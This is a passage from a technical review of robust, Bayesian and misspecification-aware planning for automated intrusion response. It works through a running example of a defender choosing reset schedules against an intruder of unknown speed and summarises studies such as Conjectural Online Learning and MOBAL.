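An uncertainty set can also limit how often the worst case occurs. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) includes a family of sets named "lightning does not strike twice", which cap the number of times the parameters may depart from their estimates. If the intruder can move at 0.20 for at most two hours in each cycle and otherwise moves at 0.05, the 8-hour schedule costs no more than 0.489 an hour, compared with 1.367 if he can move at 0.20 throughout.

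Another reply is to minimise the largest regret, which gives the 3-hour schedule. This is a sensible compromise if the defender can estimate the best achievable cost at each speed well enough.

The remaining reply, distributional robustness, assumes the worst about how likely each speed is, rather than about the speed itself. Suppose the defender is confident only that the chance of a fast intruder is between 10 and 30 percent. The worst prior in that range is 30 percent, and the best schedule against it is a reset every 4 hours, with an average cost of 0.570 an hour. He no longer plans as if the intruder were certain to be fast, but he also avoids planning for a 10 percent chance when the true chance is 30. Galesloot and colleagues cite a 2021 version for POMDPs by Nakao and colleagues, which they describe as less conservative than the standard approach. In that version, the planner receives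 additional information after each period.

### Worst-case defence of simulated networks

In *Robust Defense Strategy for Network Security Against Unknown Attack Models*, KazemiNajafabadi and Imani applied worst-case planning to a network of ten machines. They model the network as a Bayesian attack graph, in which each arrow carries the probability that an attacker who holds one machine compromises the next. At every step the defender chooses which machines to reimage (reinstalling their software). The defender knows a short list of possible attack graphs but not which one is true, and chooses the action whose worst result over the list is best.

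In one experiment, the three possible attackers entered through different machines. When the first attacker was the real one, the policy planned for that attacker did best and the robust policy came second. The policies planned for the other two attackers did worse than choosing machines at random.

In another experiment, four attackers entered at the same points but took different routes through the network. Averaged over 100 runs, the robust policy kept the number of compromised machines between 2.71 and 2.95, whichever attacker it faced. Policies planned for a single wrong attacker left between 2.28 and 5.72 compromised. In two of the four cases, one of those policies did better than the robust one, by 0.05 and 0.43 machines. But planning for the wrong attacker could also leave nearly twice as many machines compromised as the robust policy did.

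KazemiNajafabadi and Imani also let the attacker switch at random between the four models during an attack. The robust policy did better than the average single-model policy at every switching rate. Its calculation suits this case because it allows for a different attack graph at every state and step. When the attacker keeps to one graph, the calculation is more pessimistic than necessary.

These results are encouraging, but the test leaves out much of what makes intrusion response difficult. The defender sees exactly which machines the attacker holds. The score depends only on how many machines are compromised, so it doesn't penalize needless reimaging and can't reveal over-caution. The attackers differ mainly in their routes rather than their speed. The method also has to list every combination of compromised machines. Ten machines have 1,024 combinations and about a million transitions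 between them, while twenty machines would have about a trillion transitions.

Keith studied a smaller network in which the defender must rely on imperfect sensors. Three machines each have one of three threat levels, and the defender assigns two monitors to them at every step. One monitor reports the correct level 80 percent of the time. The other is supposed to be right 90 percent of the time, but its real accuracy could be anywhere from 50 to almost 100 percent. The probabilities that a threat grows or fades are known almost exactly, so the uncertainty is about the second monitor's accuracy rather than the attacker's speed.

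| Policy | Network state identified, accuracy as assumed | Network state identified, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Planned for 90 percent accuracy | 51.1% | 14.1% |
| Planned for 50 percent accuracy | 38.7% | 16.0% |
| Robust over the whole range | 41.0% | 22.8% |

The robust policy does 10 percentage points worse when the monitor works as expected and 9 points better in the worst case. It also beats the policy planned for 50 percent accuracy in both columns, although the difference in the first is within the margin of error for 25 simulations. Putting the most pessimistic value into an ordinary planner therefore can't always replace robust planning, although it works for a defender who resets on a fixed schedule.

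Keith's score in this problem rewarded certainty about the state of the network, whether or not the policy's belief was correct. In the worst case, the policy planned for 90 percent accuracy still scored better than the robust one because its belief was more certain, even though that belief was wrong 86 percent of the time.

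## Position three: learn the speed while acting

The third approach treats the intruder's speed as another hidden variable and adds it to the state, as a worst-case planner with a short list of speeds does. But here the defender chooses a prior over speeds instead of guarding against the most damaging prior, and updates it at each step based on whether an alert arrives.

With the speed in the state, the look-ahead also covers what the defender will learn. It simulates the next alerts, the revised estimate of the speed, and the better decisions he could then make, so an action that is slightly worse in the short term may be best overall because it is informative. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) contrasts this with planning on a frozen belief, which averages over the candidate models using today's probabilities and treats those probabilities as fixed. The 5-hour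 schedule for the 80/20 prior came from a frozen belief. If the prior is right, a defender who also learns can't do worse on average, because he can ignore what he learns.

Slade, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2018), in *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this helps a simulated robot push a box whose mass, friction and balance are unknown and drifting. One planner used the best current estimate and updated it after every step. A second searched ahead and accounted for all future learning. A third, less computationally demanding search accounted for uncertainty only in the next step. Over 100 simulations per condition, the three did about equally well when random disturbances were small. When disturbances were large, both searches did much better than the first planner, but the difference between the two searches was often within the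 margin of error.

The robot has an advantage over the defender because it learns something about the box from every push. The defender learns about the intruder's speed mainly by waiting, which also gives the intruder time to reach the asset.

### Counting moves that nobody sees

If the defender could see every move, learning the speed would only take counting. Suppose he starts with imaginary counts of 1 hour in which the intruder advanced and 19 in which he did not, which gives an estimate of 1/20, or 0.05. An observed advance raises this to 2/21, about 0.095, and an observed hour without one lowers it to 1/21, about 0.048. With more than two possible next states, the planner keeps one count $\phi$ for each and estimates

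$$T_\phi(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{\phi^a_{ss'}}{\sum_{x}\phi^a_{sx}}$$

The counts define a Dirichlet distribution (a Beta distribution when there are only two outcomes), which describes how likely each set of transition probabilities is and narrows as the counts rise. According to *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Duff had already shown that when states are visible, learning and acting together form a single planning problem, exponentially larger than the original.

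A defender who can't see the moves doesn't know which count to raise. *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, 2007) solves this by putting the counts into the hidden state. A hypothesis then consists of a stage and a set of counts, plus a second set of counts for the signals if the detector is also unknown. At each step the update splits every hypothesis into one for each possible move, raises the matching count, and weights each new hypothesis by the probability of the move and of the signal. This turns the problem into an ordinary POMDP with a known model but infinitely many states.

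Suppose the counts are 1 and 19 and an alert occurs in the first hour after a reset. If the intruder is still at the door, the counts become 1 and 20, and this hypothesis has a weight of $0.95\times0.1=0.095$. If he got inside, they become 2 and 19, with a weight of $0.05\times0.3=0.015$. After rescaling, the weights are 86 and 14 percent, and the average speed estimate has risen from 0.050 to 0.054. An hour without an alert would have lowered it to 0.0495. The alert changes the estimate much less than an observed advance, which would have nearly doubled it.

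Splitting multiplies the hypotheses. Ross and colleagues prove that there can be up to $|S|^{t+1}$ hypotheses after $t$ steps, where $|S|$ is the number of states. For three stages and 12 hours, that bound is 1.6 million. The running example needs far fewer, because the intruder only moves forward and makes both moves at the same speed. Histories that end in the same stage with the same counts merge, which leaves 13 hypotheses after 12 hours.

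Counts can also rise without limit, but once they are large, one more observation hardly changes the estimate. Ross and colleagues use this to prove that a planner can cap the counts, leaving finitely many states, and still keep the error within any chosen tolerance. The theorem is of little practical help because the cap can be very large. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a largest cost of 20, the planner needs a cap of about 1.7 million counts for each state and action to guarantee the discounted cost of every plan to within 20, the cost of one lost asset. Ross and colleagues expected the finite model to be intractable even in small problems, so for their experiments they kept a handful of hypotheses and searched two or three steps ahead.

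In the tiger problem, the agent started out believing that its hearing was right 62.5 percent of the time, when the true figure was 85 percent. The tiger moved after every episode but the agent kept its counts, and its average reward rose over 100 episodes. Two hypotheses were enough if the planner kept the most probable ones, while random sampling needed 64. In the second problem, which was closer to tracking an intruder, a robot had to follow one of two people whose habits of movement it didn't know, and it saw the person's position correctly 80 percent of the time. With 16 hypotheses chosen to preserve the value of the belief, the robot learned the movements and a better policy. With 64 random ones, it did no better than if it had stuck to its prior.

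### Tree search and factored models

Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, made the approach practical for larger problems. Monte Carlo tree search simulates random futures and spends most of its simulations on promising actions, so it never has to enumerate all the hypotheses. In their version, each simulation starts from one hypothesis drawn from the belief, consisting of a state and its counts. Copying the table of counts for each simulation took most of the time. They reduced the work by drawing one complete model at the start of a simulation and keeping it, using the average probabilities implied by the counts instead of drawing new ones, and storing only the counts that changed. They prove that the search still converges to the best policy for the planner's belief.

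In the test problem, an administrator looks after a network of computers that fail at random. The penalty is 1 for checking a computer, 20 for rebooting it, and 10 per step for each failed computer. The basic version of the planner needed more than four seconds to run 1,000 simulations when the table held 200,000 counts. With the changes combined, the planner handled 5 million parameters within a five-second limit. In a network of three computers, it started with transition probabilities that were each off by 0.15, and its results improved over 100 episodes.

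A table of counts keeps separate counts for every combination of working and failed computers, so what the planner learns about a computer in one combination doesn't carry over to the others. Faster search doesn't fix this. Six computers already need 55,744 counts. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs*, Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018) describe the state by separate features and learn which features influence which, together with the probabilities. What the planner learns about one feature then applies in every state that shares it.

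In one of their tests, an aircraft has to avoid an obstacle that moves up and down, and the planner's model effectively has the obstacle's speed wrong. The model has the obstacle staying put 90 percent of the time, but it actually stays put 50 percent of the time, so it moves five times as often as modeled. The factored planner learned faster than the one with a plain table, but none of the planners had finished learning after 500 episodes, even though each received a noisy reading of the obstacle's position at every step.

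Learning the structure can also reduce performance. In a tiger problem with seven irrelevant features added, a planner that never refreshed its hypotheses got worse over time. In some runs it settled on a structure in which the sounds were unrelated to the tiger, and from then on it opened doors at random. Katt and colleagues prevented this by occasionally generating new hypotheses that fit the whole history.

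### One unknown number

A defender who trusts his detector and the order of the stages doesn't need a table of counts. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) separates an agent that has to learn its transition and observation tables from one that knows the tables for every context but not which context it is in. A defender who doesn't know $q$ is in the second position, because each value of $q$ fixes the whole transition model. Roboticists call such problems hidden-parameter POMDPs. In *Learning Attentive Neural Processes for Planning with Pushing Actions* (2025), for example, the hidden parameters are fixed properties of an object that affect how it moves when a robot pushes it.

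The defender lists some candidate speeds and gives each a weight $w(q)$. Each speed carries its own belief about the intruder's stage, which the planner updates as if that speed were true. After a signal $o$, the planner multiplies each weight by the probability that its speed gave to that signal,

$$w'(q)\propto w(q)\sum_{s'}O(o\mid s')\,\bar b_q(s')$$

where $\bar b_q$ is the belief after the predict step. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) starts from the same fact, that every candidate parameter has its own belief process. Twenty candidate speeds and three stages make 60 numbers to track, which any computer can handle.

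For the two speeds used throughout, three quiet hours and an alert give these results:

| Hour | Signal | Chance of the signal, $q=0.05$ | Chance of the signal, $q=0.20$ | Probability of fast, from 50% | Probability of fast, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | silence | 89.0% | 86.0% | 49.1% | 19.5% |
| 2 | silence | 88.2% | 82.4% | 47.5% | 18.4% |
| 3 | silence | 87.6% | 79.7% | 45.1% | 17.0% |
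| 4 | alert | 12.9% | 22.3% | 58.6% | 26.2% |

The quiet hours are slightly more likely if the intruder is slow, but the alert is stronger evidence that he is fast. Together, the four signals are only about 1.4 times as likely if he is fast as if he is slow. They are therefore weak evidence of his speed, even though the two speeds imply very different beliefs about his position after these signals.

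*Online Learning for Unknown Partially Observable MDPs* (Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar, 2021) uses this update for problems in which the transitions are unknown and the detector is known. Its planner draws one candidate at random according to the weights, acts for a while as if that candidate were true, and then draws again. This method, known as Thompson sampling or posterior sampling, doesn't compute the value of finding out which candidate is true. It is much easier to compute because each draw leaves an ordinary POMDP to solve. In the running example, however, the method does worse at first than a fixed schedule. Under the 80/20 prior, a defender who draws a speed and follows the best schedule for it has an 80% chance of resetting every 8 hours and a 20% chance of resetting every 2 hours. Before he has learned anything, his average loss is 0.510 an hour, compared with 0.482 if he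 resets every 5 hours.

### Whether the lesson comes in time

The main objection is that an intrusion may be over before the defender has learned anything. A factor of 1.4 moves the best fixed schedule from 5 hours to 4 for the defender who began at 20 percent, and from 3 hours to 2 for the one who began at 50 percent. But by each defender's own revised estimate, these changes save only about 0.003 and 0.015 an hour, respectively.

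The time needed to gather stronger evidence depends on how often the defender resets. The likelihood ratios from successive cycles multiply, so their logarithms add. Dividing the logarithm of 20 by the average gain in the logarithm per cycle gives roughly the number of cycles before the alerts favour the fast speed by 20 to 1. The figures below assume that the intruder is fast and keeps the same speed after each reset, and that the defender resets on a fixed schedule while recording the alerts.

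| Reset every | Cycles until 20 to 1 | Hours | Times the asset is lost meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 701 | 701 | 0 |
| 2 hours | 142 | 283 | 5.7 |
| 3 hours | 54 | 162 | 5.6 |
| 5 hours | 18 | 89 | 4.7 |

With any schedule longer than an hour, the fast intruder reaches the asset about five times before the alerts expose him. The defender could act on less evidence. If he starts at 20 percent, he needs odds of only 4.5 to 1 to justify resetting every 2 hours. On a 5-hour schedule, he reaches those odds after about nine cycles, by which time the intruder will have reached the asset more than twice.

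Frequent resets slow learning because fast and slow intruders trigger alerts at similar rates at first. In the hour after a reset, the chance of an alert is 14 percent for a fast intruder and 11 percent for a slow one. The gap widens only as the fast intruder gets further ahead, and the next reset sends either one back to the start. The defender keeps its weights on the two speeds, but the reset erases the progress that later alerts would have revealed. So a defender that begins to suspect a fast intruder and resets more often also learns more slowly.

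The same problem limits the theory. Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues prove that with finitely many candidates, total regret grows only with the logarithm of time. Their proof requires the candidates' predictions of the next signal to differ by at least some fixed amount after every possible history and action. If a rebuild takes a server offline for an hour, every candidate speed predicts the same signals for that hour, and the condition fails. The running example meets the condition by a small margin. The guarantee also includes a constant that scales roughly as $1/\beta^2$ for small $\beta$, where $\beta$ is the rate at which the planner's doubt disappears. At $\beta=0.001$ the constant is above 4 million.

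### Fast intruder or noisy detector

So far we have assumed that the defender knows exactly how his detector behaves. If he doesn't, he may be unable to tell a fast intruder from a noisy detector. Suppose he resets every hour and sees alerts in 14 percent of hours. A fast intruder could produce that rate, but so could a slow one if the detector's false alarm rate is 13.2 percent instead of 10. No amount of data from hourly resets can separate the two cases, because they predict the same alert rate and he has nothing else to compare. Longer cycles can separate them, because by the third hour after a reset the alert rate would be 23 percent with the fast intruder and 16 percent with the slow intruder and noisier detector.

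Planners that learn everything at once are more prone to this. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) tested expectation-maximisation, the usual way to fit a model with hidden states. The method consistently produced models that predicted future observations correctly but had the wrong transition and observation probabilities. Such a model may be good enough for choosing among familiar actions, but its speed parameter would not be a reliable estimate of the intruder's speed. Katt and colleagues similarly point out that even if the true counts approach the right proportions, the planner's belief about those counts might not.

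The defender can therefore benefit from measuring the false alarm rate separately, on machines he knows to be clean. This removes one of the two explanations, and he can gather the data without time pressure.

### Learning across incidents

A single intrusion is short, but an organisation may see many, and a security company thousands. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) analyses learning over repeated episodes of limited length. The planner draws a model from its beliefs at the start of each episode, follows the best policy for that model to the end, and then updates its beliefs. Its total regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode tends to zero.

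The rate of that decline depends on the signals. If they reveal enough about the state, the bound is polynomial in the size of the problem. This requires at least as many different signals as states, and the running example falls short because it has two signals for three stages. In the general case, the bound grows exponentially with the length of an episode, and Tang and colleagues prove that some problems are that hard. For two signals, two actions and 12 hours, the exponential factor alone keeps the bound on average regret above 1 for about 17 million episodes. Learning a single number is much easier than the worst case the bound covers, but the defender can't work out from the bound how much easier it is.

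These results also assume that every episode has the same unknown model. If each incident brings a different intruder, the defender can use past incidents to form a prior over intruders' speeds, but still has to learn the current intruder's speed. Treating all the data as evidence about one common speed can slow that learning. For example, six completed steps that took 20 hours each give 6 hours with an advance and 114 without, a speed of 0.05. If a new intruder then advances five times in 25 observed hours, a speed of 0.20, the pooled estimate rises only to 11/145, or 0.076. With a prior that lists slow and fast intruders separately, the estimate would rise much sooner.

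### How much the prior decides

Each incident provides so little evidence that the defender's actions depend mostly on the prior. The next table gives the best fixed schedule for each of four priors over the same two speeds.

| Prior chance that the intruder is fast | Reset every |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8 hours |
| 20% | 5 hours |
| 50% | 3 hours |
| 60% | 2 hours |

The prior also affects how the defender responds to alerts. After three quiet hours and an alert, a defender who started with a 50 percent chance of a fast intruder puts the chance that the intruder has moved at 58 percent, while one who started with 20 percent puts it at 44 percent. If both reset when the chance of movement reaches 50 percent, only the first resets. A more extreme prior takes longer to overcome. If the defender starts with a 1 percent chance of a fast intruder, the evidence has to favor a fast intruder by 112 to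 1 before resetting every 2 hours becomes the best schedule. If the defender starts at zero, no amount of evidence is enough. The Bayesian guarantees also no longer hold if the true speed isn't among the speeds the defender considers. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which proposes an explicit belief tracker for language models, acknowledges that its own guarantees have this limit.

More computing power doesn't help with a bad prior. Katt and colleagues gave the planners an accurate prior when they compared them on six computers. A noisy prior had made the comparison uninformative, because better planning only brought the policy closer to the best one for the mistaken belief.

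Approximate belief tracking can eliminate a possibility that the planner considers unlikely but that is true. *Using POMDP-based Approach to Address Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation for Self-Protecting Software* (Liu and Tahvildari, 2023) simulates a defender of three cloud servers against attackers who want to mine cryptocurrency on them. The planner tracked the attack with a particle filter, which represents the belief with a limited number of sampled states and discards those that don't fit the signals. When the assumed attack rate was 0.8 below the true one, the filter consistently ran out of samples because none of them had the attack moving fast enough. When the planner overestimated the rate, it suffered fewer compromises but kept taking servers offline. Liu and Tahvildari propose Bayes-adaptive learning as the remedy but did not test it. A planner that learned the rate with the same kind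 of filter would have to deliberately retain some samples with high attack rates.

### Better priors, probing and caution

Supporters of learning accept that the prior matters, but argue that every other method also relies on one, only less openly. Planning on a best estimate of 0.05 amounts to a prior of 100 percent on that value. A defender who knows that two of the last ten intruders were fast can start with a 20 percent prior on a fast intruder, without claiming to know more. The prior can also be rough, since neighbouring schedules have nearly the same expected loss. If the right prior is 30 percent instead of 20, using the 5-hour schedule adds only 0.008 an hour to that loss.

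The defender can also probe for the intruder's speed. Inspecting each machine before wiping it works much better than deliberately waiting longer, which gives the intruder the time he needs. If the inspection shows which stage the intruder had reached, a defender who resets every hour gets evidence of 20 to 1 after about 21 cycles instead of 701, and never loses the asset. On a 5-hour schedule he needs about 5 cycles instead of 18 and loses the asset about once. Tang and colleagues mention a line of research by Lee and colleagues that likewise assumes the states are revealed at the end of each episode. In practice an inspection takes skilled labour and may miss a careful intruder. Under the 80/20 prior, knowing the speed is worth at most the 0.088 an hour calculated earlier, so inspections are worthwhile only if the intruder, or others like him, will be around for long enough.

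The remaining reply is to keep the prior but average over only the worst part of it. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies planners that maximise performance over the worst share of models under the current belief. Suppose a defender with the 80/20 prior plans for the worst 40 percent of cases. These include 20 percentage points for the fast intruder and 20 for the slow one, so he plans as if the odds were even and resets every 3 hours. If he plans for the worst 20 percent, only the fast intruder is left and he resets every 2 hours, as a worst-case planner would. As he learns, the weights change and so does his caution, which a fixed uncertainty set doesn't allow.

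Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same measure to the total result of a run, so their planner guards against both bad luck and a bad model. They write the problem as a two-player game and solve it approximately with tree search. Their method clearly outperformed the alternatives in their experiments, but it works only when states are visible, so a defender who works from alerts can't yet use it directly.

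## Position four: assume that every available model is wrong

Learning the attacker's speed works only if the true speed is among the candidates, and worst-case planning protects the defender only if that speed is in the uncertainty set. In *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024) do not assume that the attacker's or the defender's candidate models include the true one. Each side has a probability distribution over possible models, and both distributions may give the true model probability zero, so the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning no longer hold.

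Hammar and colleagues' motivating case is NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Security researchers first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, so many organisations followed their ransomware procedures. But its makers wanted destruction rather than ransom, and the mistake delayed effective responses. In a smaller example, a defender blocks incoming connections and concludes that the intrusion is over, while the attacker returns through a backdoor that uses outgoing ones. Attackers make such mistakes too, for instance when they map a network whose configuration the defender keeps changing. In slides on the same work, Hammar and colleagues argue that no realistic model captures every detail, so misspecification is normal.

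### What Bayesian learning converges to

The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when none of the candidate models is true, Bayesian learning settles on those closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average amount by which the true model's log-probability for the data exceeds the candidate's. It is zero if the candidate predicts the data as well as the true model does, and positive otherwise.

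Suppose the intruder in the running example lies low for six hours after each reset and then advances with probability 0.20 in every hour. The defender resets every 8 hours and considers only constant speeds. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that an inspection after each reset shows in which hours the intruder advanced. If $q_t$ is his true chance of advancing in hour $t$, the divergence per hour of a constant speed $q$ is

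$$K(q)=\frac18\sum_{t=1}^{8}\Big[q_t\ln\frac{q_t}{q}+(1-q_t)\ln\frac{1-q_t}{1-q}\Big]$$

The divergence is smallest at the average of the true speeds, $(6\times0+2\times0.20)/8=0.05$. It is 0.073 there, compared with 0.083 at a speed of 0.025 and 0.090 at 0.10. Each hour, the log odds between two candidate speeds grow on average by the difference in their divergences, so after about 180 hours the odds favour 0.05 over 0.10 by 20 to 1. More data makes the defender more confident in 0.05, although the intruder never moves at that speed.

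The fit looks good by most checks. The model predicts 0.4 advances per cycle, which is the true average. The defender already uses the best schedule for a speed of 0.05. His actual cost is 0.225 an hour, lower than the forecast of 0.268, because the intruder reaches the asset in 4 percent of cycles instead of the predicted 5.7 percent.

Yet a reset every 7 hours would cost only 0.143, because the intruder would have one hour to move and needs two. The constant-speed model hides this advantage by putting the cost of the 7-hour schedule at 0.270, slightly worse than the 8-hour one. Extra caution doesn't help either, since the worst-case schedule for speeds from 0.05 to 0.20, a reset every 2 hours, costs 0.500.

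### A fit that depends on the schedule

The defender's own schedule determines which hours he gets to observe, so it also determines which speed fits best. For the same intruder:

| Reset every | Best-fitting constant speed | Best schedule for that speed | Real hourly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0 | 12 hours | 0.250 |
| 7 hours | 0.029 | 12 hours | 0.143 |
| 8 hours | 0.050 | 8 hours | 0.225 |
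| 9 hours | 0.066 | 6 hours | 0.342 |
| 12 hours | 0.095 | 4 hours | 0.658 |

A defender who resets every 4 hours never sees the intruder move and concludes that the intruder is harmless. A defender who happens to choose the ideal interval of 7 hours sees so little movement that he concludes he can wait 12. If he used only the data from his latest schedule, he would alternate between 12 hours and 4 forever. If he pools all his data, as a Bayesian does, he settles at 8. When his pooled estimate of the intruder's speed is too low, he resets less often and sees more movement, which raises the estimate. The opposite happens when it is too high.

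The 8-hour schedule and the speed of 0.05 together form a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept that the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) states two conditions for such an equilibrium in a Markov decision process. The policy must be optimal if the assumed model is true, and the assumed model must have the smallest KL divergence of all the candidates on the data that the policy generates. The definition does not require the policy to perform well in reality.

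Zhu and Han prove that at least one equilibrium exists when states are visible, under conditions that include a continuous set of candidate models and that the system keeps returning to every state under every policy. With a short list of candidates, the defender may never settle on one. For example, suppose he considers only speeds of 0.03 and 0.10. If he starts with 0.03, he uses 12-hour cycles, and their data fit 0.10 better. He then switches to 0.10 and uses 4-hour cycles, in which he sees no movement, so 0.03 fits better. Hammar and colleagues describe a game with one server in which states are hidden and there can be several equilibria or none.

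*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) singles out equilibria that are robust to experimentation, and the defender's 8-hour schedule is also hard to change through experiments. As long as he interprets them through the constant-speed model, an occasional 7-hour cycle only lowers his estimate of the intruder's speed. He could ignore the model and compare the actual results of the two schedules, but the intruder reaches the asset in only 4 percent of the 8-hour cycles, so the defender would need 74 of them for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one loss.

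### Conjectural Online Learning

Hammar and colleagues turn these ideas into an algorithm, Conjectural Online Learning (COL). In their main model the hidden state is the number of compromised servers. Each time the attacker strikes, he gains a server with probability $p_A$, which plays the part of the attacker speed, and a recovery by the defender returns the number to zero. At every step the defender does the following:

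1. He reads the new alerts and uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the candidate models, and of candidate values for how many steps ahead the attacker plans.
2. He draws one candidate of each kind at random according to those probabilities. This draw is his conjecture.
3. He updates his belief about the number of compromised servers.
4. For each action, he simulates a few steps ahead in the conjectured model, assumes that a simple base strategy takes over afterwards, and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. This kind of look-ahead is called rollout.
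5. He takes that action and starts again.

In most of the simulations, the defender's base strategy was to recover the servers once the probability of compromise reached 75 percent. The attacker learned by the same procedure but saw the true state as well as everything the defender saw.

The random draw is the posterior sampling of the previous section. What COL adds is a theorem for the case where the truth is missing. Write $\rho_t(\theta)$ for the probability of candidate $\theta$ at time $t$, and $K(\theta,\nu_t)$ for its divergence from the truth, averaged over $\nu_t$, the beliefs the defender has held so far. Then, for a finite list of candidates,

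$$\sum_\theta \rho_t(\theta)\,\Big[K(\theta,\nu_t)-\min_{\theta'}K(\theta',\nu_t)\Big]\to 0$$

In the long run, the defender puts almost all his probability on the candidate models that best fit the data his own behaviour has produced. If both sides' strategies also converge, they converge to a version of the Berk–Nash equilibrium. The theorem requires the true parameters to stay constant, and it gives no rate of convergence. Hammar and colleagues leave bounds for limited data to future work, which is a large gap for a defender whose intruder may need only ten hours.

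Their performance theorem has two parts. Rollout never costs more than the base strategy, provided that both costs are calculated in the conjectured model. And if the conjecture correctly predicts the next $\ell$ steps, the gap between rollout and the best possible strategy is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^{\ell}}{1-\gamma}$$

times the gap for the base strategy. Several of the experiments used $\ell=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, which makes this factor 198, so the bound would allow rollout to be far worse than the strategy it started from. The factor drops below 1 only when the defender looks 528 steps ahead, and the computing time for exact rollout grows exponentially with the number of steps. The condition is also hard to square with the premise of the method, because a defender with a wrong model has no particular reason to expect correct predictions from it.

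#### What the experiments tested

To find out how alerts behave, Hammar and colleagues built a digital twin of a network with 64 servers, ran attacks on it and collected about 100,000 measurements. They then tested COL in four simulated scenarios and once on the twin.

One simulation gave both sides the wrong speed. The true value of $p_A$ was 1, so every attack succeeded, but the 17 candidates ran from 0 to 0.8. Starting from equal probabilities, the defender's distribution shifted towards 0.8, the nearest candidate, over 200 steps. This confirms the convergence theorem, but the misspecification is mild, since attacks that succeed 80 percent of the time probably call for a similar response to attacks that always succeed. The results also show only how long the learning took, not how much worse the defender performed with the wrong model.

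In most of the other scenarios, the defender's list of models included the correct one. In one, he had to infer whether the network had 12 clients or 9, and his probabilities settled on the correct number after 18 steps. When the number of clients changed at every step, the probabilities never settled.

COL took 13 minutes to converge when the defender had two candidate models and 30 minutes when it had 192. Fictitious play, an older method in which each side keeps responding to the other's average past behaviour, needed about 4,800 minutes, though Hammar and colleagues caution that it solves a different problem.

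On the twin, the researchers compared COL with Snort, a widely used program that detects and blocks suspicious traffic. After 50 minutes, they raised the chance of a high-priority alert from 5 to 30 percent for an ordinary client and from 30 to 80 percent for the attacker. COL blocked about as little client traffic as a version of Snort that reacts only to high-priority alerts, and about as much attacker traffic as a version that reacts to medium-priority ones. That is a good result for adapting to change, but the defender's list contained exactly the two alert patterns that the researchers used, so it always included the correct one.

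### MOBAL: planning on a rounded belief

Hammar and Li (2025), in *Online Incident Response Planning under Model Misspecification*, keep the Bayesian conjecture but replace rollout with dynamic programming. Their method, MOBAL, first compresses the conjectured model into a finite one, because a belief can take infinitely many values even when there are only three stages. It rounds every belief to the nearest point on a grid, and the planner can solve the resulting finite problem again whenever its conjecture changes. With a grid in steps of 10 percentage points, the three stages of the running example have 66 possible beliefs.

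Rounding adds its own error, and a coarse grid can keep the defender from suspecting a slow intruder. At an assumed speed of 0.05, a silent hour after a reset raises the probability that he is inside from 0 to 3.9 percent, which rounds back to 0. In the compressed model, the defender would then never become more suspicious, however long the silence lasted. At 0.20, the same hour gives 16.3 percent, which rounds to 20. A finer grid solves this for three stages, but for the 16 joint states of Booker and Musman's network, even a grid with steps of 10 percentage points has about 3.3 million beliefs.

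Hammar and Li tested MOBAL on CAGE-2, a public benchmark in which a defender protects a simulated company network, and report that it handled a wrong model better than earlier methods did. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025) describes a related method and gives an idea of how much computing time compression saves on this benchmark. The method's basic policy took 8.5 minutes to compute and had an average cost of 62, while a standard reinforcement learning method had a cost of 326 after 1,000 minutes of training.

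### A good fit can be a bad guide

KL divergence gives no extra weight to the predictions that matter for the defender's decisions. For the intruder who lies low, a constant speed of 0.06 fits the 8-hour data slightly worse than 0.05, with a divergence of 0.0744 instead of 0.0734. But it calls for a reset every 7 hours, which cuts the real cost by more than a third. It would take about 3,200 hours of records to favour 0.05 over 0.06 by 20 to 1, and that evidence would lead the defender towards the worse schedule.

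Rollout can't correct this, because it evaluates actions with the same conjecture. A defender who looks ahead assuming an attacker speed of 0.05 would keep the 8-hour schedule, whichever base strategy he started from.

The most serious limitation is that a person still chooses the candidates. Zhu and Han partly automate the choice with a procedure that drops poor candidates and adds new ones close to the good ones. In a toy problem with three visible states and a fixed list of four candidates, their basic learning rule selected the least wrong one in about 82 percent of rounds by the end of 1,500 rounds. They had made the candidates by adding different amounts of noise to the true model, so the best was nearly right. Their test of the refinement procedure searched a range that included the true model. If every candidate assumes a constant speed, a finer search will never produce a model of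 an intruder who waits for six hours.

A wrong family isn't always so harmful. In *Beyond Best Response* (2026), a defender sets up decoys against an attacker who makes mistakes. The defender assumes the wrong mathematical form for those mistakes, but still does better than by assuming that the attacker makes none. The paper attributes this to both the assumed and the true form spreading errors smoothly over the attacker's options. But an intruder who waits and then rushes differs from a constant-speed one in the feature that matters for timing resets.

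If the defender thinks of the right pattern, he can learn it quickly. With "six quiet hours, then 0.20" on his list, about five 8-hour cycles of inspection records would favour it over a constant 0.05 by 20 to 1. He can also discover that the right pattern is missing from his list without knowing what it is. Under a constant speed, advances should occur about equally often in every hour of the cycle, and the probability that ten advances would all fall in the last two hours of eight is about one in a million. Updating the odds between constant speeds will never reveal this mismatch, so the defender has to check for it separately.

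### Letting a language model propose the attack

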